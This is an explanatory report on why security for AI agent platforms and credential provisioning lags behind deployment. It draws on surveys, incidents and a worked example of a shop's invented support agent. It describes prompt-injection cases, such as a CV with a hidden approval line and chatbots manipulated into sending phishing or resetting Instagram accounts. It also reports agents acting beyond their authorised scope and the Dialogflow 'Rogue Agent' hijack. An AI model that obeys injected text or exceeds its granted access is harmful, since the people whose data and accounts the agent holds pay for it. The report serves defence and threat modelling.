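# Security of AI agent platforms and provisioning workflows, and why it lags behind deployment

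## What agent platforms do and what attackers want from them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human input at each step. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next. A tool is a function that the agent can call to interact with outside systems, for example to search a database, send an email or make a payment. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something.

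An agent platform is a service or software for building agents, giving them access to other systems and running them. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source platform that users install on their own machines and connect to their email, calendars and files. By May 2026, it had more than 360,000 stars (marks of approval) on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) also counts over 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025.

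Provisioning is the work of creating the accounts, resources, permissions and credentials that an agent, or the software it builds, will need. A credential, such as a password, proves to a service who is calling it. Provisioning may take only a few clicks, and some platforms let agents open their own accounts. The access granted at this stage determines much of what an attacker could later do through the agent.

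### One request from start to finish

Consider an invented example. An online shop runs a customer-support agent that reads tickets, can look up any of 200,000 customer records and can issue refunds of up to $50. When the shop set the agent up, a developer gave it three credentials, for the ticket system, the customer database and the payment service. One morning a customer writes that a $32 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The ticket then takes the route that Pirch and colleagues trace for agents of the OpenClaw type:

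1. The ticket reaches the gateway, the component that filters who may send the agent messages. The runtime, an ordinary program that runs the agent's loop, assembles one long text from the shop's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, any stored memory and the ticket itself.
2. The runtime sends this text to the model. The model returns a short structured message that requests a tool call: the customer lookup, with the order number from the ticket.
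3. The runtime parses the message and runs the tool's code. That code attaches the database credential to a request and sends it to the customer database, which checks the credential and returns the record.
4. The runtime adds the record to the text and sends everything back to the model. Now the model's output requests the refund tool, for $32. The tool's code calls the payment service with the payment credential, and the payment service moves the money.
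5. The runtime adds the confirmation, the model writes a reply, and the gateway delivers it to the customer.

The payment service received a well-formed request with a valid credential but not the ticket behind it, so it would have processed the refund even if the model had requested it for a bad reason. The customer database also relies on the credential alone, and the one that opened this customer's record opens the other 199,999 as well. The customer sees only the final reply, while the text that the runtime has built up may contain the whole record. Pirch and colleagues treat this difference as a security matter in its own right, since intermediate messages can contain sensitive data even when nobody means to show it to the user.

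### Keys, tokens and scopes

The invented shop's credentials would probably include an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. An API key is a long random string that the service issues to a customer, whose software sends it with every request. The service treats anyone who sends the key as the account holder. Many API keys never expire, so they work until somebody revokes them.

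OAuth is a standard for a different situation, in which a user wants one program to act for them at another service without learning their password. The user logs in at the service itself and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues the program a token, which is a credential for a stated purpose and often has an expiry time. The approved permissions are the token's scope, meaning the actions and data it allows. A token for the invented shop's payment account might allow only refunds, so the service would reject a request to change the shop's bank details even if the token were valid.

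Each service decides how narrow its scopes are. The shop's customer database may offer a scope for reading all customer records but none for reading only the record of the person who wrote the current ticket. A developer who wants the agent to work then has little choice but to grant access to all 200,000 records. Most API keys and tokens also work for anyone who has them, so a copy can be used from any computer unless the service ties the credential to a particular machine or program.

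*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authenticating a requester, which means verifying an identity, from authorising one, which means granting access. A credential check at the database authenticates the agent. Authorisation happened earlier, at provisioning, and may have been careless. The invented agent's grant breaks the paper's principle of least privilege, which says that a program should get only the access its job needs. The usual modern reading adds that the program should have this access only for as long as it needs it. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or an error, and it shortens the list of programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. The invented agent can reach every customer record at any hour, whether or not a ticket is open. Access that stays on even when it is not in use is called standing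 access.

### What differs from an ordinary service account

Companies gave credentials to software long before there were agents. A program that prints a stock report every night, for example, may have a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The program's developer decided in advance what it does, so a reviewer can read the code, list the requests it makes and limit its permissions to those requests.

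A reviewer can't learn what an agent will do by reading its code in advance, because the model chooses the actions at run time. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, contrast this with a phone app, whose developer can fix a set of permissions that the user sees at installation. For an agent, they write, "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a task in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, that the work is done. Least privilege here means that the agent can open that issue and write in its comment box, but can access nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the task. If the user then wants a summary of the same issue, the right policy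 changes, and the model's input now includes text from the page, which a stranger may have written.

How far this applies depends on the agent's design. Kim and colleagues place agents on a scale from workflows fixed by a developer to workflows the model makes up as it goes. The invented shop could hard-code the sequence of lookup, eligibility check and refund, and let the model word only the reply. The agent would then be much closer to an ordinary program, but it could not handle a customer whose parcel went to the wrong address.

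The other difference is that text the agent reads can change what it does. This is sometimes useful. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool, and in the GitLab example it may find that issue 745 depends on another issue and summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the mechanism to a program that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers also load new code with every page, but they can tell which site a script came from and can confine it. Agents mostly have no reliable way to do either.

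Prompt injection exploits the same mechanism by placing text in what an agent reads to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker writes the text into the user's input, and indirect when the attacker plants it in a web page, document or email that the agent later retrieves. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

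The title refers to SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a website form and a badly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts the next piece. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritize its operator's instructions or by marking outside text as data, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a check that works 99% of the time is a poor barrier, because an attacker can aim for the remaining 1%. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents, two of them built or wrapped with security as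 a main aim, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

In the invented shop, anyone can open a ticket, so the model receives untrusted text by design. If a ticket led the model to look up a different customer and put that person's address in the reply, the attacker would get the address without breaking in, because all the credentials would be valid and all the tools would work as intended.

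### The confused deputy

That invented ticket is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use access on their behalf that they don't have themselves. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

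The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It had the user's authority to write the user's files and its own authority to write the statistics, and it could not state which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a kind of unforgeable ticket that both names a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user who had no ticket for the billing file could not have passed one on.

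Conventional software with fixed logic can therefore be a confused deputy too, but an outsider can control more of what an agent does. Hardy's user could choose a file name, while someone who can inject text into what an agent reads may influence which tools it calls, with what arguments and in what order. For this reason, David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" and describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

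Joint guidance published in 2026 by ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security agency, and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a modern confused deputy. An organisation uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To reduce friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody considered risky. By sending carefully worded requests through the tool, the attacker gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The audit log records these as permitted actions by a trusted agent, which delays detection.

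The scenario is hypothetical and combines a compromised tool, excessive permissions and misplaced trust between agents. A second scenario in the same guidance isolates the confused deputy problem more clearly. An employee outside the privileged IT group tells a software-update agent to install a patch and also to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has the write access to do so and nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to do either.

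A real support agent failed similarly in the spring of 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions were circulating on Telegram for getting Meta's AI support assistant to add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account during a password reset. Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) attributes the incident to a bug in the account recovery system, present from April 17 to May 31. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta counted up to 20,225 accounts, disabled the chatbot, cancelled the manipulated links and forced password resets.

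This was probably not prompt injection. The recovery tool sent reset links to unverified addresses, so an attacker may have needed only to ask for one. But it fits the confused-deputy pattern well, because the assistant could start a reset on any account and nothing checked whether the person in the chat had a right to one. That check would still have been missing even if the model had resisted injected text perfectly.

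### Three things an attacker may want

An attacker may want to steer an agent, steal its credentials, or use the platform as cheap infrastructure for crime. These aims call for different defences, and defending against one may do nothing to stop the others.

An attacker who steers an agent leaves it running and uses its authority. The Instagram takeovers are one example, and *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) summarises others for small businesses. Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties (payments for reported flaws), tested customer-service chatbots over a few weekends and earned more than $50,000. One flaw was in a common feature, the button that emails a customer a transcript of the chat. Some chatbots did not properly check who was asking, so De Ceukelaire could get them to write a phishing message and send it to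 a third person from the chatbot operator's own support address. Operators can fix this by verifying the requester and restricting what the feature can send. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing indirect injection tools aimed at agents.

A thief who takes the credentials no longer needs the agent, because the stolen key works from the thief's own computer. The agent's instructions and the platform's filters don't apply there, so only the key's scope, expiry date and revocation still limit its use. In the invented shop, the $50 limit on refunds holds against a thief with the payment credential only if the payment service enforces it, because the thief can ignore a limit that exists only in the refund tool's code.

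Agent platforms attract this kind of theft because they gather many credentials in one place. An OpenClaw agent needs a key for the model it runs on and logins for each service it operates. ASD's ACSC and its partners single out credentials that never change, that several agents share or that their owners protect badly. In October 2026 OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, disclosed a breach of its Console service that may have exposed 1.4% of users' keys for AI providers (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). The software companies WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev disclosed hacks by early November. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports those disclosures alongside a wave of thefts of AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", in which criminals run language models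 on someone else's account.

Some thieves now use agents to look for credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an agent framework for offensive security, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application secret proves to a service that a request comes from a particular registered program. With one, the attackers' agents could act as that program inside the organisation that had registered it. On December 1, Fadilpašić's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (2026) reported a ten-day campaign whose victims paid for most of it.

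Attackers with the third aim open an ordinary account and use the computing power, model, web hosting and respectable address that the platform gives every customer. They don't need a victim's agent or key. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, also lets anyone publish small web apps called Spaces and offers an AI site builder named DeepSite. Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), a newsletter from a company that sells reputation data on internet addresses, relays two investigations of their criminal use. Aikido Security found 42 phishing pages on Spaces that imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft and PayPal. DeepSite had generated 29 of those pages. JFrog found 3,501 malicious Spaces across about 175 accounts, which advertised game cheats and led visitors towards software that steals passwords. Both firms sell security products, but their counts are specific, and Hugging Face disabled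 the Spaces that JFrog found.

AI developers see the same pattern with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and ordinary fraudsters. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such misuse is.

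The direct victims of attacks with this third aim are usually outsiders, such as a person who types a password into a fake Microsoft page. Other customers of the platform are also harmed, but less severely. Reput.io's service now returns the verdict "investigate" for the domain that hosts Spaces and for every Space under it, including legitimate ones.

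## Why security comes after deployment

The invented shop gave its agent access to every customer record before considering hostile tickets. Three surveys from the second half of 2026 suggest that many real organisations also deploy agents first and address security later. The companies that ran the surveys sell security or API products and benefit when readers worry, so it matters whom they surveyed and what they asked.

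### How far behind security is

Illumio, which sells network segmentation software, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of them now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. In the same survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The 62% figure is the most direct evidence of the lag because it concerns the order of events. But "AI tools" includes chatbots as well as agents, and people are more likely to agree with a statement than to volunteer it.

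In the same survey, 84% of respondents claimed they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A company can know which databases its agent connects to and still lack a record of each query, which it would need after an incident.

*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey about agents by Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs. Of the nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives surveyed, about four in ten had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents, and 9% had a process for retiring an agent. Only a quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production, so many of the others may have had no agents to retire. Even so, if the 9% and the quarter describe the same respondents, at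 most a little over a third of the organisations with agents in production had a retirement process.

Postman sells Passport, which governs agents' access to APIs. Chehab (2026) writes in *Enterprises: Stop Handing Out API Keys!* that Postman built it after its own move to agents made scattered credentials a more serious risk. The company therefore knows the problem first-hand, but it also has a commercial reason to describe it as common.

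The third survey comes from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm that worked for Cequence Security, which sells API and agent security. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the main results. The 65% combines the 29% of respondents who reported measurable impact on their organisation with the 35.6% who caught a near miss. According to TechInformed, the survey defined out-of-scope behaviour as an agent acting "outside its intended scope or authorized access", which could cover anything from stealing a database to answering an off-topic question.

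EMA's survey had 202 respondents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, but this sample was probably not random. Cequence describes the respondents as IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. The results are therefore weak evidence about small firms like the invented shop. EMA also found that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege. Including respondents who were only somewhat confident makes this gap look larger.

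Incident rates vary widely between surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 47% of its respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. A release on AAP, an Australian news agency, reports a figure of 98% from a study by Economist Enterprise, supported by the security vendor Rubrik. That study covered more than 800 business decision-makers, all at organisations already running agents in live environments. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Illumio's figure as 76%, which includes cases where AI only recommended something risky.

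| Survey | What counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise | A disruptive incident related to an agent | 98% | AAP |
| Illumio | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | 76% | Lagonsin |
| EMA | An agent acting out of scope, including near misses | 65% | Mascellino |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A security incident involving an agent | 47% | Cloud Security Alliance |

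None of these numbers is a reliable incident rate. The surveys agree much more closely on record-keeping. About half of Illumio's respondents could not audit every action, and just over 46% of EMA's could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days.

Survey sponsors have an interest in reporting large security gaps, but surveys that mostly ask leaders may make controls look better than they are. In a survey summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 65% of senior executives said their organisations could respond to data leaks and prompt injection, compared with 35% of staff.

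Some organisations do hold agents back for security reasons. 24x7 reports a survey by Apono, a vendor of access-management software, in which 98% of cybersecurity respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope. Auth0's *Okta’s Businesses at Work 2026 Report* describes adoption as cautious, with 82% of businesses at a limited to moderate level. Security can still lag behind deployment, because a company can delay one project for months and launch another without safeguards. Stopping a project doesn't always remove its risk either. EMA found that organisations had paused or dropped about 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of these still had working credentials.

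### Permissions are hard to define in advance

At the invented shop, the developer who sets up the agent doesn't know whether it will need old orders, delivery addresses or past complaints. If the developer grants too little access, tickets fail and colleagues complain the same day, whereas granting too much has no visible effect. Three months later, someone could check the logs to see which records the agent had used, but narrowing its access then might break a rare case that had been working.

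Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice president of industry strategy, told Zorz that organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Figures on reviews fit this account. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. That figure is from Syskit, which sells software for governing Microsoft 365. Cequence reports that two-thirds of EMA's respondents let agents run on broad standing permissions, which they review periodically, rarely or never.

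But companies also leave access switched on when they know exactly what the job involves. CyberArk (2026), which sells software for controlling powerful accounts, had Censuswide survey 500 US practitioners in November 2025. Only 1% had fully adopted just-in-time access, which grants a privilege for a task and removes it afterwards. At least half of privileged access was always on for 91% of respondents. Such access includes the accounts of database administrators, whose duties companies have understood for decades.

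Reluctance to slow work down probably explains more of this. In CyberArk's survey, 66% of respondents said that traditional reviews of privileged access delay projects, and 63% said that employees bypass controls to move faster. In a 2026 report by Delinea, a CyberArk competitor, cited in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, 74% of organisations said that agents and other non-human accounts needed standing access to meet uptime expectations, and 59% said they had no viable alternative. Uncertainty about how an agent will be used can explain why it is first given broad access, but fear of delays and outages better explains why that access isn't narrowed later.

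Tighter access controls don't have to slow people down. Chehab writes that Passport cut onboarding for new Postman engineers from weeks to hours. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is plausible that an engineer who doesn't have to collect a dozen keys can start sooner.

### Services built for people and agents without owners

Most online services expect a person to fill in a form, log in and read the documentation. A developer who connects an agent to such a service may have to give the agent a person's login, and the service then can't tell the two apart. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey report that the identity vendor Strata commissioned, says that most identity systems were built for humans.

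In *AI Agents has 1,016 providers* (2026), the API directory APIs.io rates 417 of the 1,016 companies it lists under "AI Agents" as "human-only" on its readiness measure. Ordinary services are unlikely to do better, since these companies are in the agent business themselves. Postman's survey supports this, with only 13.2% of respondents saying their APIs were ready for agents. Readiness means that software can use a service, but doesn't guarantee that it can do so safely.

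These figures support the claim that services don't suit agents, but they don't establish how much insecurity results. In Postman's survey, 43.2% of companies that call themselves API-first (they design an API before the software around it) let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that are not API-first at all. If poor APIs were the main cause of shared credentials, we would expect API-first companies to share them less often. API-first companies run more agents, which may account for the difference. Pogorelec reports the researchers' warnings that the survey shows only correlation and that executives and directors are over-represented in the API-first group.

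Another explanation is that nobody owns the agent. A sales manager asks for it, a developer builds it, the IT department runs the server, and each can assume that someone else is watching the agent's permissions. Nandakumara thinks that the business leader who approved the agent's use should answer for the outcome, and that the security team becomes the owner by default when nobody names another one.

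The surveys cover lists of agents more than owners, but a company can hardly assign an owner to an agent it doesn't know about. EMA found that 47% of its respondents lacked a reliable inventory, and fewer than a quarter of Postman's respondents kept a list of the agents they ran. Okta, another identity vendor, drew on more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they had permission to do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that agents often borrow human or shared identities, which makes it harder to trace an action to whoever is responsible for it.

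The lack of a named owner is therefore a likely cause, but naming one isn't enough. In Postman's survey, API-first companies are more likely than others to name an owner for each agent, yet they also share credentials more often.

### Instructions, standards and the criminal's view

A company can tell a model not to do something, or it can make the action impossible. At the invented shop, the $50 limit on refunds could be a line in the model's standing instructions, or the payment service could reject any larger refund regardless of the model's output. The instruction takes a minute to write and requires no change to the payment service.

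Illumio's survey suggests that companies know that limiting an AI's access is the stronger protection and often don't act on it. Lagonsin reports that 69% considered such limits more important than trying to foresee every threat, but only 25% chose a defined set of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. According to Zorz, that option came last, while guardrails, meaning instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, came near the top.

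The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents could name only two controls, so some who didn't choose defined permissions may have had them anyway. Outside containment, which also limits access, ranked near the top too. Illumio sells containment, so its questions may have favoured that kind of answer.

Other surveys had similar results, though. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), also published under the name of the security vendor Netskope, surveyed 1,253 professionals. It found that 31% relied mainly on written policy and compliance, and that 23% enforced rules at the point where the AI acts. In EMA's survey, 34.2% checked an agent's authority at the moment it attempted an action. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the EMA report, concludes: "The gap is between what's written down and what's enforced." So there is fair evidence that companies rely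 on instructions and policies where they could set hard limits. It is unknown whether they trust the instructions or simply find them cheaper.

Immature standards are a weaker explanation, although standards for agents are new. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software flaws, released its first Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025, a month after OpenClaw's first release. The Cloud Security Alliance found that organisations without a strategy for agent security often fall back on their existing compliance frameworks, which were written for other systems. BetaNews' *Rapid adoption of agentic AI runs ahead of security readiness* covers an older EMA study, which found that a significant number of organisations deployed agents before they had a written policy on agent identity.

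Missing standards can explain why two companies log agents in differently, but they are a poor excuse for giving an agent access to everything. Saltzer and Schroeder described least privilege in 1975, and nobody needed a new standard to see that a refund agent shouldn't be able to read 200,000 records. In Illumio's survey, 82% of respondents said that agents need fundamentally different controls from traditional software, but according to the Australian-led guidance, established security principles still apply.

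Another common explanation is that designers study how customers will use a product but not how criminals will. A product team tests whether honest users can finish a task, because it loses sales when they get confused. It may never ask what a dishonest user could do with the same feature. The chatbots that emailed transcripts to anyone fit this description, as does Meta's support assistant. A platform that lets agents open their own accounts invites the same mistake, because making sign-up easy also makes it easy for fraudsters.

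This explanation is plausible, but only anecdotes support it. A flaw in a finished product doesn't show whether its designers overlooked attackers or saw the risk and launched anyway. Finding out would require comparing design documents from many companies, including those whose products turned out to be safe. The closest evidence in the surveys is Syskit's figure on permission reviews, but a company can review permissions without asking how an attacker would use them.

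### The economics of shipping first

These explanations leave open why companies don't put more effort into solving the problem. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause information insecurity at least as much as technical difficulty does. He borrowed several ideas from economics, and three of them apply to agent platforms.

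The simplest reason is that buyers can't tell how secure a product is. The economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which only the sellers know which cars are bad. Buyers then pay no more than an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling. Software buyers have a similar problem. Suppose a shop compares two agent platforms, one of which spent four extra months developing a way to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. Both process the same refund equally well in a demonstration. The shop can compare features and prices but not the quality of the protection, so the extra four months may earn the vendor nothing. In a later survey of the field, Anderson and Moore therefore treat measuring risk as a condition for managing it better.

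Vendors also benefit from releasing early. A platform becomes more useful as more people use it and write add-ons for it, and customers who have built on it find it expensive to leave. The first platform to become popular can therefore keep its lead even if a rival is safer. Anderson concluded that it is rational for a vendor to ship early and fix security in a later version. Vendors have another reason to leave out strict controls at first, because these make work harder for the outside developers a young platform needs to attract.

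The surveys offer some support. In the Economist Enterprise study that AAP carried, 90% of respondents said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. The release attributes this to competitive pressure, but the 90% figure doesn't show why it happens. In Illumio's survey, 56% said they were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year before. Deloitte, which sells consulting on such matters, warns that adding oversight later is likely to be slower and costlier than designing it in. That may be true, but many new products fail before their vendors face that expense, so a vendor can still prefer to wait.

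Finally, other people bear part of the loss from a breach. Suppose that launching four months early is worth $2 million to a platform, and that the missing protection creates a 10% chance of a breach costing $50 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so society would be better off if the platform waited. But if the platform would pay only a fifth of the breach's cost, and its customers and their customers would pay the rest, its expected loss is $1 million, and it comes out $1 million ahead by launching early.

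Cash machines provide the best evidence that this matters. Banks in countries with strong customer rights suffered less fraud, according to Anderson's *Economics and Security Resource Page*. They could not dismiss complaints, so they took more care. Banks elsewhere had less reason to look for a fault when a customer disputed a withdrawal.

Losses from agents can fall on several parties. The people who typed passwords into phishing pages on Hugging Face had no contract with the site. If the invented shop's agent leaked an address, the customer would suffer most, but the shop might lose business and face a regulator. Companies that deploy agents therefore have a stronger reason to be careful than the calculation suggests platforms have, and 29% of EMA's respondents had already felt measurable effects. Nandakumara, who works for a vendor, says that regulators and courts hold the organisation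 that switched an agent on responsible, so "the vendor is never the answer". If this is right, the customer is held responsible when the default permissions chosen by the platform are too broad.

The economic argument is well supported in older industries and fits what agent vendors do, but it is still an inference when applied to agent platforms. To test it, researchers would need to compare the security of platforms that face different liability rules, as the cash-machine comparison did with banks.

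### Whether cloud and mobile computing lagged in the same way

One objection is that security always comes after deployment in new kinds of computing. Amazon opened its S3 storage service in 2006 but did not introduce separate user identities with their own permissions until 2010. Before that, colleagues on the same account had to share its keys, much as agents share credentials now. The first Android phone went on sale in 2008, and for years users had to accept every permission an app asked for or not install it. Android did not let them refuse individual permissions while an app was running until 2015. Anderson's paper, which is older than both examples, was about desktop software.

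Many agent incidents also involve old failures, such as unpatched software. The O'Reilly article describes an attack that the security firm Sysdig documented in June 2026. Sysdig believes it was the first ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from end to end. The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. A fix had been available since April 2025, but the server's owner had not installed it.

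AI adoption is fast, and it may be faster than the adoption of cloud or mobile computing was. O'Reilly cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, which found that employees' use of unapproved AI tools had tripled to 45% of the workforce. Illumio's 70% describes a change within a single year. Neither figure has a counterpart from the early years of cloud or mobile computing, so they can't confirm that adoption is faster this time.

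The gap also seems to be growing. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that only 37% of organisations have a formal AI policy, fewer than the year before. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders expect agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within the next year. Both figures come from companies that sell security software, Darktrace and Rubrik, and the second is a forecast, which is weaker evidence than a measured decline. Postman's surveys don't establish a decline either, because they asked different questions. Its *2025 State of the API Report* (2025) found that 24% of developers designed APIs for agents, while 13.2% called their APIs ready for agents a year later, and designing for agents is easier than being ready for them.

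There is a stronger case that the security gap for agents differs from earlier gaps in kind than that it differs in speed. An employee who signs up for an unapproved storage service puts company data at risk. An unapproved agent can also read text from strangers, call other services and send data out, with whatever permissions its environment gives it. Cloud and phone companies narrowed their security gaps by building limits into their platforms, and agent platforms can do the same for access. They have no equivalent fix for prompt injection, which David C expects may never go away completely, so until access limits arrive, an agent with too many permissions is exposed to anyone who can write to it.

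## Listing the ways in before an agent goes live

A threat model is a written list of the ways someone could misuse a system and the harm each could do. The best time to write one for an agent is before provisioning, when the developer can still decide not to issue a credential. A small company can do this without a formal method or a security department. Five questions would have pointed towards the flaws in three agent platforms that researchers published in July and August 2026, although customers could not always have found the full answers on their own.

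### The five questions

1. Who can edit the agent? Editing covers its instructions, tools, code, approval settings and schedule. Count anyone who can import a ready-made configuration, and check whether the agent can edit itself.
2. Who can put text in front of it? Customers can, and so can the author of any web page, document or email that the agent reads.
3. What does it share with other agents? Two agents that look separate on the administrator's screen may use the same server, folder, memory or credential.
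4. What can it reach? List the data, actions and network addresses available to the agent's tools. Then do the same for any code the agent runs, which can often reach more.
5. Who could reach the platform without logging in? Include anyone who can open an account without approval, since a login that anybody can create keeps nobody out.

The answers should name people and systems, with numbers where possible. An answer like "the support team" could include a contractor who left in March, and nobody would notice until they wrote out the names. Each answer should also state the worst thing that could happen if that person were dishonest or a thief had their laptop. The model's good behaviour shouldn't count as a protection, because prompt injection can change it.

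The table gives answers for the invented shop's support agent. Since launch, the shop has added a second agent, which tells customers the opening hours.

| Question | The invented shop's answer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who can edit the agent? | Two developers, the support manager and a contractor who left in March | The contractor could rewrite its instructions |
| Who can put text in front of it? | Anyone with an email address | A ticket could lead it to look up the wrong customer |
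| What does it share with other agents? | A server and a folder with the opening-hours agent | Someone who took over the opening-hours agent could read support tickets |
| What can it reach? | 200,000 customer records, refunds of up to $50 each and any website | An attacker could copy records or collect many small refunds |
| Who could reach the platform without logging in? | Anyone, because its sign-up page is public | A stranger could open an account and look for the agent's settings |

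The $50 limit applies to each refund, and the shop never set a limit on the total, so 1,000 false tickets could cost $50,000. The shop can fix other entries on the list the same day by deleting the contractor's account and closing the sign-up page.

### Rogue Agent

Dialogflow CX is a Google Cloud service for building chatbots and voice assistants, which companies use for customer support, financial services and healthcare. Developers use a Playbook to set out how a conversation should go. They can also add Code Blocks, which are short Python programs, where the chatbot needs to calculate something or call another service. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains how a person with permission to edit one of these chatbots could have taken control of others. Varonis sells data-security software, and it tested the flaw only in its own Google Cloud environment.

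The cause was that all agents with Code Blocks in the same project (a customer's grouping of cloud resources) shared one execution environment on servers that Google managed. Varonis found no restrictions on what the Python code could do there. It could connect to the public internet and change system files, including the program that ran the Code Blocks for all of these agents. Code from one agent could therefore replace that program, and the altered version would run whenever somebody wrote to any of them.

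The altered program could read a whole conversation and send it elsewhere. It could also make the chatbot reply with any text the attacker chose. Varonis describes a fake request to log in again, which would have collected passwords during a conversation the customer had good reason to trust. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the Dialogflow console would look normal while the altered program kept running. Google's logs did not record the replacement.

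To exploit the Rogue Agent flaw, an attacker needed one permission, dialogflow.playbooks.update, on a single agent. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) notes that the flaw affected only organisations that used Playbooks with custom Code Blocks, and that an outsider without access could not exploit it. The attacker would have needed editing rights or the stolen login of someone who had them, which isn't hard to get in a company where dozens of people edit chatbots.

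Varonis found two lesser weaknesses in the same environment. Some customers use VPC Service Controls to keep data from leaving their Google Cloud resources, but the Code Blocks ran outside that perimeter and could send data to any server. Code could also obtain access tokens for a service account belonging to Google. That account had few privileges, so the tokens were of little immediate use, but they would have become more dangerous if Google had given the account more access.

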